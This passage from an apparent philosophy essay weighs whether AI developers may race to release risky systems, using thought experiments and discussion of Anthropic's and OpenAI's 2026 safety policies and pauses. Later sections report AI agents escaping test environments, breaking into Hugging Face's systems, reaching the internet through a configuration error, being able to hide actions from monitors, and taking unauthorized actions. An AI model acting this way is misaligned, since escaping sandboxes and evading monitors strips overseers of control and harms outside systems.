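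RACE's risk to any one person is small, about the same as an American faces from half a week of traffic. According to *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019), about 100 people die in motor accidents in the United States every day. In a population of roughly 340 million, that is a chance of one in a million every three or four days.

Hansson's test explains why RACE might be unacceptable all the same. A farmer in a village without electricity would run the same risk as the developer's chief executive, might get nothing from the new system, and could never impose a comparable risk in return. The developer could reply that advanced AI will bring medicine and expert advice to the village. It may, but nothing in RACE obliges the company to share those benefits, and a hope that they will spread isn't yet a fair scheme. (Whether racing works to the farmer's advantage also depends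 on what the rival would otherwise do.)

Häggström doubts that informed consent, as used in medicine, can work for a risk that affects so many people. He cites Hansson, who points out that if every person had a veto, no project affecting many people could go ahead. With anything less than a veto, some people couldn't opt out, and Hansson thinks it would then be wrong to call the arrangement informed consent. Häggström instead wants collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. But elections in one country would still give the farmer no say if he lived in another.

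### Small risks and large totals

Whichever account is right, it has to permit some risks. People who drive might hit someone, people who use a gas oven might blow up the building, and people who cook for friends might poison them. A rule against every risk would forbid all three, but a rule against only acts that are certain to do harm would permit too much, because almost nothing is certain. So the limit has to be somewhere in between.

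Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, gives a principled reason to permit everyday risks. She starts from Woollard's account of what makes a person's body and belongings her own. Someone who could never switch on an oven or drive a car, in case it hurt somebody, would have little control over her body or belongings. So she may run such risks if they are small enough and giving them up would severely restrict her life. This reasoning doesn't permit a man to drop stones from his balcony onto the pavement for fun, because he can easily find another hobby. A ban on releasing an AI system early would burden the developer far more than giving up a hobby would burden him. But it would leave the company's staff free to live as they like, so Unruh's reason supports RACE much less than it supports driving.

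The probability below which people may ignore a risk can't be the same for every harm, either. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a button that gives whoever presses it a modest benefit but might kill one person. The chance of a death is just low enough that people may ignore it. Then the person about to press the button learns that it might kill a million people, with the same probability. Clearly she should think again. So even if a one-in-a-million chance of killing one stranger were negligible, it wouldn't follow that RACE's chance of killing everyone is negligible.

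Separate risks also add up. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, discuss a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. An absolutist who forbids killing the innocent may shoot him if he means to kill them, but not if he has no idea what he is doing. Nobody can be sure which is true. A deontologist might permit the shot as long as the chance that he is innocent is below some limit, say 5%.

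Suppose a second skier threatens ten other people on another slope, and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. That chance is within the limit for each skier, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, which is over the limit. So it seems that the rescuer may shoot either skier but not both.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008) that constraints protect individual people, not groups. Each skier can object to being shot only if *he* is too likely to be innocent, and neither is. The pair has no separate right of its own, so the rescuer may shoot both.

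This reply seems good in the skiers' case, because each shot endangers a different man. It doesn't help with AI releases, which endanger the same people every time. Someone who lives through one dangerous release and then faces another has been exposed to both risks and can object to the combined risk on her own behalf.

Häggström's paper on such releases, dated the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, opens with a thought experiment. You are in the back of a taxi with the two people dearest to you when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so you refuse.

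Häggström thinks that Altman had even more reason than the taxi driver to hold back, because nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk from releasing GPT-5, far more lives were at stake, and the driver at least asked his passengers. The comparison is a little unfair to Altman, since a useful product for many millions of people is worth more than five minutes. GPT-5 caused no catastrophe, but that doesn't show the release was safe, because an act with a small chance of catastrophe usually causes none.

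Häggström agrees that some risks are too small to matter. He thinks even crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. For a one-in-a-million chance, he repeats the calculation he used for RACE and gets 8,000 expected deaths. He gives that figure great weight but won't call such a risk forbidden on that basis alone, because decision theorists have never agreed on how to treat tiny chances of enormous losses.

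He then turns to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who suggested in 2023 that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction we would accept in order to continue developing AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%, partly because he hopes that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give a figure for himself, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. He admits that others may contest that judgement.

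Aaronson's 2% is for AI development as a whole, and allowing each release its own 2% would be a serious mistake. If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 82% after 10 releases and 49% after 35. Häggström says that "a few dozen releases" would be enough to make catastrophe more likely than not, which isn't many when several companies are each bringing out new versions.

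The combined risk depends heavily on whether the releases' risks are independent. Suppose every company uses the same safety method, and there is a 2% chance that the method has a flaw that would kill everyone the first time a powerful system relied on it. If the first release goes well, the method is sound, so the 35 releases together carry a risk of only 2%. The real situation is probably somewhere between this case and full independence. Surviving one release is some evidence that the next will be safe, but it is weak evidence if the next system is much more capable.

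At RACE's odds, it would take nearly 700,000 such releases to make a catastrophe as likely as not, so the developer's own release may well fit within a sensible limit. But the limit has to cover everyone's releases together, and somebody has to divide it among the companies. Without an agreed division, every company can truthfully say that its own contribution is small. If the whole industry were allowed a 2% risk and planned 35 releases, an equal share would be only about 0.06% per release.

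### The paralysis argument

Adding up effects leads to a much stranger problem for deontologists. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that ordinary constraints on doing harm, together with some facts about the distant effects of our actions, require us to do almost nothing. They find this conclusion so absurd that they think some part of ordinary deontology must be given up.

The argument starts from the fact that which child a couple has depends on the exact moment of conception. A delay of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other people on the road, and some of them may conceive a child that day, so a single trip could change who is born. Any child who exists because of the trip will grow up, delay other people and change who is born next.

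Some of these new people will cause deaths. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. So the shopper can expect that, because she went out for milk, some people will eventually die young and others will avoid an early death. Each group could grow into the thousands or even millions, and she has no reason to think that either will be larger.

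The next premise is that if she goes out, she does these distant harms, but if she stays home, she only allows whatever harms happen instead. Deontologists think the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it.

Deontologists also usually think that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons to benefit people. Otherwise the lives the shopper saves might make up for the ones she takes. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a pair of magic dice. Anyone who rolls them gains a dollar, but a low total saves someone's life and a high total kills someone. A deontologist would not roll the dice, and what the shopper does is very similar to rolling them.

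The argument also needs the premise that there is no more reason to save people oneself than to let them be saved. In an invented example, a death that the shopper causes counts 3 against an option, a death that she allows counts 1 against it, and a life saved counts 1 in its favour, whoever saves it. One unforeseen death and one unforeseen rescue will follow whatever she does. Going out then scores −3 + 1 = −2, and staying in scores −1 + 1 = 0. But if a life that she saved herself counted 3, going out would also score 0 and the argument would fail.

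MacAskill and Mogensen defend this premise with an example. You have a vial of a drug and can either use it to save one person or let someone else use it to save five people you can't reach. Clearly, you should let the other person save the five. If the difference between saving people yourself and leaving it to others mattered as much as the difference between killing and letting die, you would have to save the one.

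The last premise is about scale. With a thousand unforeseen deaths and a thousand rescues, going out is behind by 2,000, and the benefit of shopping is too small to make up the difference. Even rescuing a drowning child might not be enough, because the rest of her life and the lives of her descendants would add to the unforeseen effects. (When outcomes are uncertain, MacAskill and Mogensen multiply each score by its probability, which doesn't change the result.) So the shopper should do as little as she can.

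One objection is that the distant deaths depend on other people's choices. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with the example of an arms dealer who sells weapons to a murderous dictator. The dealer can't excuse himself by pointing out that the dictator gives the orders, or that she would have bought the weapons elsewhere.

Others might say that the chain of causes is too tangled for the shopper to count as doing harm. The reply is a thought experiment in which a conjuror invites you to press a button on a huge box. Pressing it will set off millions of hidden mechanisms, and then the person in the middle of the front row will die. If you pressed it, you would be killing that person, however little you knew about how the box worked.

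Their own solution is to accept that people should devote their lives to improving the very long-term future. The benefits could justify acting because they are on the same scale as the unforeseen harms. This is extraordinarily demanding, and it may not work. A project that makes a long human future more likely also makes a long and terrible one more likely. If harms count for much more than benefits, that risk could make the project impermissible too.

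### Two replies

Unruh thinks that the constraint loses its special force in the shopper's case. She describes a woman, Ann, who puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it will probably fall on the traffic. In another version, a rock is already there, and Ann can't simply take it away but replaces it with an identical one. The new rock is just as likely to fall, but at a different moment, so it may hit a different car. If it does, Ann has done that harm, but the drivers were in just as much danger before she touched anything.

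The shopper resembles Ann in the second version. As far as the shopper can tell, her trip is as likely to prevent the early death of any given person who might be alive in 200 years as to cause it. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023) explores the principle that if an act doesn't raise anyone's risk, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. With the invented numbers, a death that the shopper causes would then count only 1 against going out, and both options would score 0.

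She tests the idea on a vaccination campaign in which a few vials are contaminated and nobody has time to find out which. An officer can take the vaccine from either of two equally contaminated stores, and picks the one that requires less paperwork. The officer's choice will almost certainly make some people ill who would otherwise have stayed well, but it doesn't change anyone's chance of falling ill. Most people would let her choose on that basis.

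MacAskill and Mogensen take a counterexample from Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose on-board AI prevents it from braking for a pedestrian if stopping would cause more than one patient inside to die. Everyone in the town would be more likely to survive with the ambulance, yet buying it seems wrong. Unruh answers that each kind of harm must be considered separately. The ambulance makes people more likely to be run over, even if it also makes them more likely to be rescued. Likewise, a company that raised its customers' risk of one cancer and lowered their risk of another by the same amount would still have raised their risk of the first.

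Her answer needs a way to tell when two harms are of the same kind, and a critic could insist that all road deaths are the same kind of harm. That is a real weakness in the ambulance case. It matters less for the shopper, who doesn't raise anyone's risk of any kind of harm, however narrowly we define the kinds.

*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, reports another reply, from David O'Brien, that appeals to the doctrine of double effect. According to this doctrine, harm that someone intends, as an end or as a means, is harder to justify than harm they merely foresee. The shopper doesn't intend anyone's death, even as a means, so she may go out if constraints cover only intended harm.

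But this reply permits too much. Foot's rescuers may not drive over a person trapped on the road to save five others, even though they don't intend his death. Chappell expects most deontologists to want to keep that verdict, so they would also need a constraint on foreseen harm. An AI developer could likewise say that it doesn't intend to kill everyone. If that were enough, RACE would break no constraint however high the chance of catastrophe, although the expected deaths could still count against it. Unruh's reply is better because it allows the shopper to go out without excusing everyone who means well.

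### Does the argument favour halting?

The paralysis argument does not favor HALT over CONTINUE or RACE, even though withdrawing a system sounds like doing less. A company that halts still has to write to its customers, switch off machines and find its engineers other work. These actions change people's days, and so they change who is born. HALT will therefore lead to unforeseen deaths and rescues, as the other two options will.

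The company might affect the world less in later years if it closed for good. MacAskill and Mogensen consider someone who seals herself in a bomb shelter in Utah so that nothing she does can disturb anyone else, but they point out that she would first have to buy the shelter, travel there and stock it, which would affect other people. Closing a company would too. Even if it could be done quietly, the same reasoning would apply to every bakery, so it gives no reason to halt an AI system in particular.

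Someone who accepted their solution and worked for the long-term future would have to ask which option makes extinction least likely, and on the figures in the example, that option isn't HALT.

### How an AI release differs from a trip to the shops

The shopper and the developer both know that people may die because of what they do, and neither can say how or when. So the difference between them can't be that the developer can predict the details. Unruh imagines someone who could spill an unknown chemical into a well. This person knows the chemical will eventually leave poison there, but not when, or what the poison will do, and still has a strong reason not to spill it. The conjuror's box supports the same point, which is uncomfortable for AI companies because they often can't explain how their systems produce a given result.

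The developer's case differs from the shopper's because the shopper has no reason to think her trip makes anyone's death more likely, while the developer has reason to think RACE does. If there were no rival, racing would raise everyone's chance of being killed by an AI system from zero to one in a million. In that case Ann puts a new rock on the rail, and Unruh's reply doesn't excuse her.

The shopper's ignorance is balanced in a way that the developer's isn't. For every story in which her trip kills someone, there is an equally plausible one in which it saves someone. The developer might argue that its possibilities also cancel out, because its system could kill everyone but could also prevent a pandemic that would have done so. But an AI system that its makers can't control is a specific danger, and people can look for evidence of it. And if Unruh is right to treat different kinds of harm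 separately, a lower risk from pandemics doesn't cancel a higher risk from AI.

The developer can also reduce the risk. Any precaution by the shopper against deaths in 200 years would have unforeseeable effects of its own, whereas a developer can test its system, limit who uses it or wait. It has to act beforehand, because nobody could be compensated after a catastrophe. Häggström thinks developers must show convincingly, before a release, that the risk is small. He argues that present tests can't show this, partly because a capable system might deceive its testers. If he is right, no real company could vouch for a figure like one in a million. A company that skipped the tests could truthfully say it had no evidence of danger, but unlike the shopper, it could have looked for some.

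## Does it justify racing ahead that a rival would do worse?

Racing would expose everyone to a new danger if the developer had no rival, but in the example it has a more dangerous one. The developer can argue that somebody will release such a system whatever it does, so people are safest if the most careful company gets there first. If it halts, its customers, investors and engineers will go to a company that takes less care. It will have no advanced systems left to do safety research on, and governments will have less reason to listen to its warnings. Everyone's chance of being killed will then be two in a million instead of one. It is hard to see how halving the danger to everyone could wrong them.

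### The defence and its defenders

Some people who argue this way are very worried about AI. One is Joe Carlsmith, who doubted that it should matter to Wilfred on his bridge whether he is killed or allowed to die. In November 2025 Carlsmith joined the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its chatbot, Claude. In an essay explaining the move, he put the chance that AI will destroy humanity's whole future at 10% or more. He didn't think better medicine or faster economic growth could currently justify any company, including Anthropic, taking such a risk to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The only viable justification he could see was that someone else might build it anyway.

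Carlsmith doesn't think the argument that a rival would do worse excuses everyone who uses it. His example is a person who says others will build AI anyway but mainly wants to be part of the action. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like, and he expects it may one day have to drop out of the race on its own. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

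Anthropic has built a similar argument into its rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its voluntary 2023 policy on catastrophic risks committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

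In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave as further reasons that governments had acted slowly, that tests often couldn't show whether a model had reached a dangerous level, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as telling Time magazine that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models.

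Anthropic dropped its old pledge to pause, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported, but its new policy still has conditional pledges. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the model is safe. It also promises to delay if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. But neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation in the invented example.

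### Jim, George and side constraints

A deontologist will answer that one company's wrongdoing doesn't entitle another to do a smaller wrong in its place. The philosopher Bernard Williams tested this idea in 1973 with a story about a traveller called Jim, who arrives in a small South American town as soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives. The soldiers' captain offers, as a guest's privilege, to let 19 go if Jim shoots one himself. Otherwise the soldiers will shoot all 20. The captives beg Jim to accept.

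Williams thought Jim probably should shoot, but he objected to how easily a utilitarian (a consequentialist who counts only people's well-being) would reach that answer. The utilitarian compares one death with 20 and gives no weight to the fact that Jim would be the killer. Williams held that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves. If Jim refuses, the captain and his men kill the captives, and it would be misleading to describe their deaths as something Jim did through the captain.

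Williams's second story is closer to the situation of people who work on AI. George, a chemist with a young family, can't find a job. An older colleague offers to get him one at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he turns it down, the job will go to a more eager man who will speed up the research. Williams thought the utilitarian was wrong to tell George to take it. Jim has to do one terrible thing, after which 19 people are freed, whereas George would have to spend his working life on a project he thinks wrong, in the hope that it will go a little more slowly than under someone else. A company that races to keep a worse one from winning is more like George, because it has to keep racing.

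Robert Nozick explained in 1974 how a moral rule could forbid someone to do a wrong that prevents more wrongs. One way to care about rights is to aim for as few violations as possible. Suppose a crime has enraged a mob, and the authorities can prevent a riot only by punishing a man they know is innocent. With that aim, they should punish him, because the rioters would violate many more people's rights. Nozick instead treated rights as side constraints, which limit what each of us may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of minimising violations. The innocent man has only one life, and nothing the rest of the town gains makes up for what he loses.

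On Nozick's view, the developer may not impose a risk on people just because the rival would impose a larger one. If it halts, it only fails to prevent what the rival does. Anthropic's concern with the risk from all developers together fits what Nozick called a goal much better than what he called a constraint. However, he left open whether constraints may be violated to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Everyone's death would surely qualify, but halting doesn't make that outcome certain, or even likely, and Nozick didn't say how to treat a small chance of it.

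People in the AI safety community have had much the same dispute. Critics of the companies say that if several people are planning to murder Bob, it is still wrong for someone else to murder him by a method that is slightly less likely to work. Defenders instead compare racing to a dangerous operation on a patient who will probably die without it. The critics reply that a surgeon needs the patient's consent.

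The comparison with surgery is better in one respect, since the developer doesn't want anyone dead and the people it puts at risk are the same people it hopes to protect. But the critics are right about consent. Surgeons may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency because they can't ask her. Jim's captives are awake, and they ask him to shoot. The 8 billion people whom RACE puts at risk could also answer, but the developer hasn't asked them. The developer might reply that they would all agree, since racing halves their risk. But they would have to believe the developer's figures, and it has an interest in believing its own system is safer.

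### Is anyone worse off?

The developer could also argue that the risk from its release wouldn't harm people, because they would have faced a greater risk anyway. This relies on the comparative account of harm, on which an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. Anthropic's policy allows similar reasoning under the name "marginal risk analysis", which means arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks that other systems unavoidably pose. If such an argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and an independent trust must approve the report that contains it. The policy also requires Anthropic to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total.

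The comparative account works well for most harms. But it has trouble with pre-emption, where one cause acts just before another that would have had the same effect. Suppose a thief steals a bicycle from outside a library a minute before a second thief arrives to steal it. The owner would have lost it in any case, so on the comparative account the first thief hasn't harmed her. The second thief found only an empty rack, so he hasn't harmed her either. She has lost her bicycle, and apparently nobody has harmed her. (Sassan, the assassin who fires just before another would have, raises the same problem.)

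Some philosophers say that to harm someone is to put her in a bad condition, such as pain or injury, whatever would have happened otherwise. Derek Parfit instead compared what happens with what would have happened if everyone in a group had acted differently. Suppose a thief steals a bicycle that a second thief would otherwise have stolen. The owner is worse off than if neither had set out to steal it, so the thieves harm her together, and the first can act wrongly by playing his part. If Parfit is right, the developer can't defend itself just by saying that its rival would do worse, because nobody would face this risk if both companies held back.

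RACE also differs from the theft in a way that weakens the developer's argument. The owner was certain to lose her bicycle, whereas people who face the rival's release will almost certainly survive it. Suppose the developer races and its system kills everyone. If the two systems' faults are independent, there was only a two-in-a-million chance that the rival's system would have done the same, so everyone would almost certainly have lived if the developer had halted. The comparative account therefore implies that, in this one-in-a-million case, the developer harmed all 8 billion people.

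The result changes if the two systems share their flaws. Suppose the rival's system has every flaw that would make the developer's system kill everyone, plus an equal number of other dangerous flaws. Then racing would never kill anybody who would otherwise have lived. Companies use similar methods, so some overlap is likely, but a developer would need good evidence before claiming that its rival's system would have failed whenever its own did.

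The developer has a stronger defence if it compares the risks people face before the release. In Unruh's example, Ann replaces a rock on a motorway bridge with another that is just as likely to fall. RACE is like replacing the rock with one that is half as likely to fall. If Unruh is right that the constraint loses its special force when an act raises nobody's risk, the chance of catastrophe in RACE gives the developer no special reason to halt. This is probably the best version of the rival defence for a deontologist, because it doesn't require giving up constraints in general. But Ann's first rock is already on the bridge when she arrives, and she hasn't caused anyone to put it there, whereas the rival hasn't released anything yet and may be hurrying because the developer is.

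### Does the rival race because the developer does?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thinks the other companies would race anyway. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that people wrongly see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In his view, too many of the people involved don't want to slow down at all. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may not care about them. If Anthropic withdrew, its competitors would be delighted and find it easier to recruit. Even if everyone who shares his worries kept away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off overall.

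Critics think Anthropic has helped to set the pace. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents a public statement on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, issued the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. According to the statement, Anthropic warns that such AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* reports that more than a thousand people have signed the statement. It argues that Anthropic has advanced recursive self-improvement more aggressively than any other company by concentrating on AI that writes software. If that is right, the defence that a rival would do worse applies poorly to this part of the race, since Anthropic would be leading it.

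Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of the criticism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that Anthropic's existence makes AI safer overall because competitors copy its safety practices. He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. He denies that this strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, but he concedes that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

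Competitors who notice Anthropic's safety practices probably notice its speed too. A faster model directly threatens their income, whereas they can ignore a new safeguard until customers or recruits ask about it. So Karnofsky could be right that rivals wouldn't slow down if Anthropic left, and the critics could also be right that rivals speed up when Anthropic pulls ahead.

A company might answer that its own effect on the pace is too small to matter. In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. On the first raid, each bandit steals one bowl. On the second, each takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he has made no difference, yet the villagers go just as hungry as they did after the first raid. Glover concluded that we have to count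 our share of a harm even when nobody could perceive it. If several companies each speed up the race a little, each is responsible for part of the total increase.

Glover's example doesn't refute a company that says someone else would take its place. If another bandit were waiting to take any bean the first left behind, the villagers would be no better off if the first stayed at home. Whether AI companies are so easily replaced is a question of fact. Some critics think that if a company gave up a business worth billions because it feared human extinction, governments and the staff of other companies would take the danger much more seriously. Karnofsky has said that before pausing over an uncertain danger, he would want to know whether people would react like that or just laugh and carry on. No leading AI company has given up its business for this reason, so neither side has direct evidence.

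Anthropic announced a much smaller step on 30 November 2026, when it put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers this a substantial delay, since leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build AI first, though he wants laws to slow the whole industry. Nolan reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that the company's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. Investors apparently didn't expect Anthropic to lose the market to a rival because of a short delay, although rumours of a breakthrough at the company may also have raised the price. A six-week delay is weak evidence of what would happen if the company stopped for good.

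The defenders also have money at stake. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and Carlsmith planned to accept shares in the company. That is a reason for outsiders to check any claim that a company has to race, though it doesn't make the defenders wrong.

### The developer's share of the risk

In the invented example, the rival will release its system if the developer halts and won't if the developer races. The table also shows what happens if either of these assumptions is false.

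| What happens | Total chance of catastrophe | Chance the developer imposes | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALT, and the rival releases | 2 in a million | none | 16,000 |
| HALT, and the rival holds back | none | none | none |
| RACE, and the rival holds back | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| RACE, and the rival releases anyway | about 3 in a million | 1 in a million | about 24,000 |

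A real developer would have to estimate the probability that the rival will release if the developer halts (*q*) and if it races (*r*). The total risk, in millionths, is 2*q* from halting and about 1 + 2*r* from racing. Racing is therefore safer only if it lowers the probability of the rival's release by more than 50 percentage points. If racing cuts that probability from 80% to 40%, the total risk is 1.6 in a million from halting and 1.8 from racing, so racing would make everyone less safe. The risk from racing would be higher still if the rival responded by hurrying its own release.

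The rival can use the same defence. Suppose each company's system carries a risk of 1.5 in a million, but each company believes that its own risk is 1 in a million and the other's is 2 in a million. Each then races to forestall the other. If both release, the total risk is about 3 in a million, which is more than the 2 in a million each was trying to prevent, even though each would have acted reasonably on its own estimates.

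On the example's assumptions, racing instead of halting does lower the total risk to everyone, as the developer claims, from two in a million to one in a million. But it raises the risk that the developer itself imposes from zero to one in a million. Someone who thinks, in line with Anthropic's policy, that the combined risk is what matters will see a strong reason to race. Nozick would object that the developer is now the one putting people in danger. Under Unruh's principle, deontologists could accept the risk because everyone exposed to it would otherwise face a larger one.

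That reasoning doesn't cover the 10 people whom racing is certain to harm. Jim's victim would have been shot anyway, but the 10 would have been unhurt if the developer had halted, except for any who are also among the 20 who depend on the old service. In return, racing lowers each one's chance of being killed by one in a million. They are in much the same position as Nozick's innocent man, who might also be a little safer if there is no riot.

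## Are halting, continuing and racing ahead the only options?

The 10 people harmed by racing ahead could object that the developer should have looked harder for another option. The invented example rules this out by giving the developer exactly three options. Real companies usually have more, and one extra option can remove a conflict between constraints. Feinberg's backpacker may break the cabin window to escape the blizzard, but if the key is hanging beside the door, he faces no conflict and has no excuse for breaking the window.

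### The least harmful means

People who think harm can sometimes be justified usually also accept a duty to use the least harmful means available. Philosophers who write about self-defence call this the necessity condition. A harm can be proportionate, meaning that the good it does outweighs it, but still be unnecessary if a smaller harm would have done as much good. The backpacker's life matters more than the furniture, so burning a table to keep warm is proportionate. But if there is firewood, he should burn that first.

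The duty is harder to apply when the milder means might fail. If the firewood is damp, he should probably try to light it, but he needn't keep trying until he freezes. The milder means also has to be available to him. An option that works only if other people cooperate isn't available the way firewood is, and this matters a great deal when a company has rivals.

### What OpenAI stopped and what it released

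In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident led to OpenAI's first pause in training, though the company also had another reason. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had "critical" abilities in cybersecurity, which roughly means that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own policy had committed it to pausing at that level, and that the company denied its new safeguards were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically.

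The pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research. It estimated that its new monitoring needed about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

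By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the critical level, but it released the model within the week under restrictions set out in *Path to Astra* (2026). A small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity abilities first, followed by more people doing defensive work. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model itself, though other filters back up its refusals.

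Later that month, a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

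The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches.

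OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had done worse in safety tests. The series continued, and in November the blogger thezvi discussed OpenAI's measurements of GPT-6.2 and of a stronger, unreleased model in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

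### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It had also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the time of the post. Anthropic admitted that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks, so models kept training on them.

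Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic describes the move as part of a security effort that began in April, which suggests that the summer pauses did not cause it.

In November Anthropic went further: it delayed its next model's training by six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models, and promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described the training delay as a precaution and not a response to a particular danger.

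| Decision | What the company stopped | What went on | Who bore the cost | What risk remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest run until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests | OpenAI, through delayed research and extra computing | The new controls could fail, and a research model got round them in September |
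| Restricted release of GPT-6 Astra | Wide access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities | Release of the model with safeguards | Users whose legitimate work the checks interrupt | Attackers might get past the safeguards |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days of reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Tests in which agents tried to escape | OpenAI, through lost training time | Flaws that nobody had found, and repairs that outsiders had not verified |
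| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its public release | Work on later models | OpenAI, and customers who wanted the model | Later models might have similar faults |
| Anthropic's summer pauses | Some cybersecurity tests and the riskier reinforcement learning | Other training | Anthropic, and evaluators who had to wait | Flawed training tasks that reviewers missed |
| Anthropic's November delay | Training of its next model for six weeks, and general release of new frontier models | Use of existing models | Anthropic, and customers waiting for new models | Rivals could carry on, and AI could still help to build its successors after 14 days |

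None of these decisions was a case of HALT, because neither company withdrew a service that people were using, so users like Ines and Karl lost nothing they relied on. The main harm to outsiders was delay, which can be serious. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. But a company that delays a useful model withholds a new benefit, so on Foot's account it only allows the harm that the model would have prevented.

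Slowing a release is therefore easier to justify than withdrawing a product, but it achieves less. A pause in training doesn't help the 100 people whom the existing system harms, and it doesn't stop the rival from continuing.

### Slowing down together

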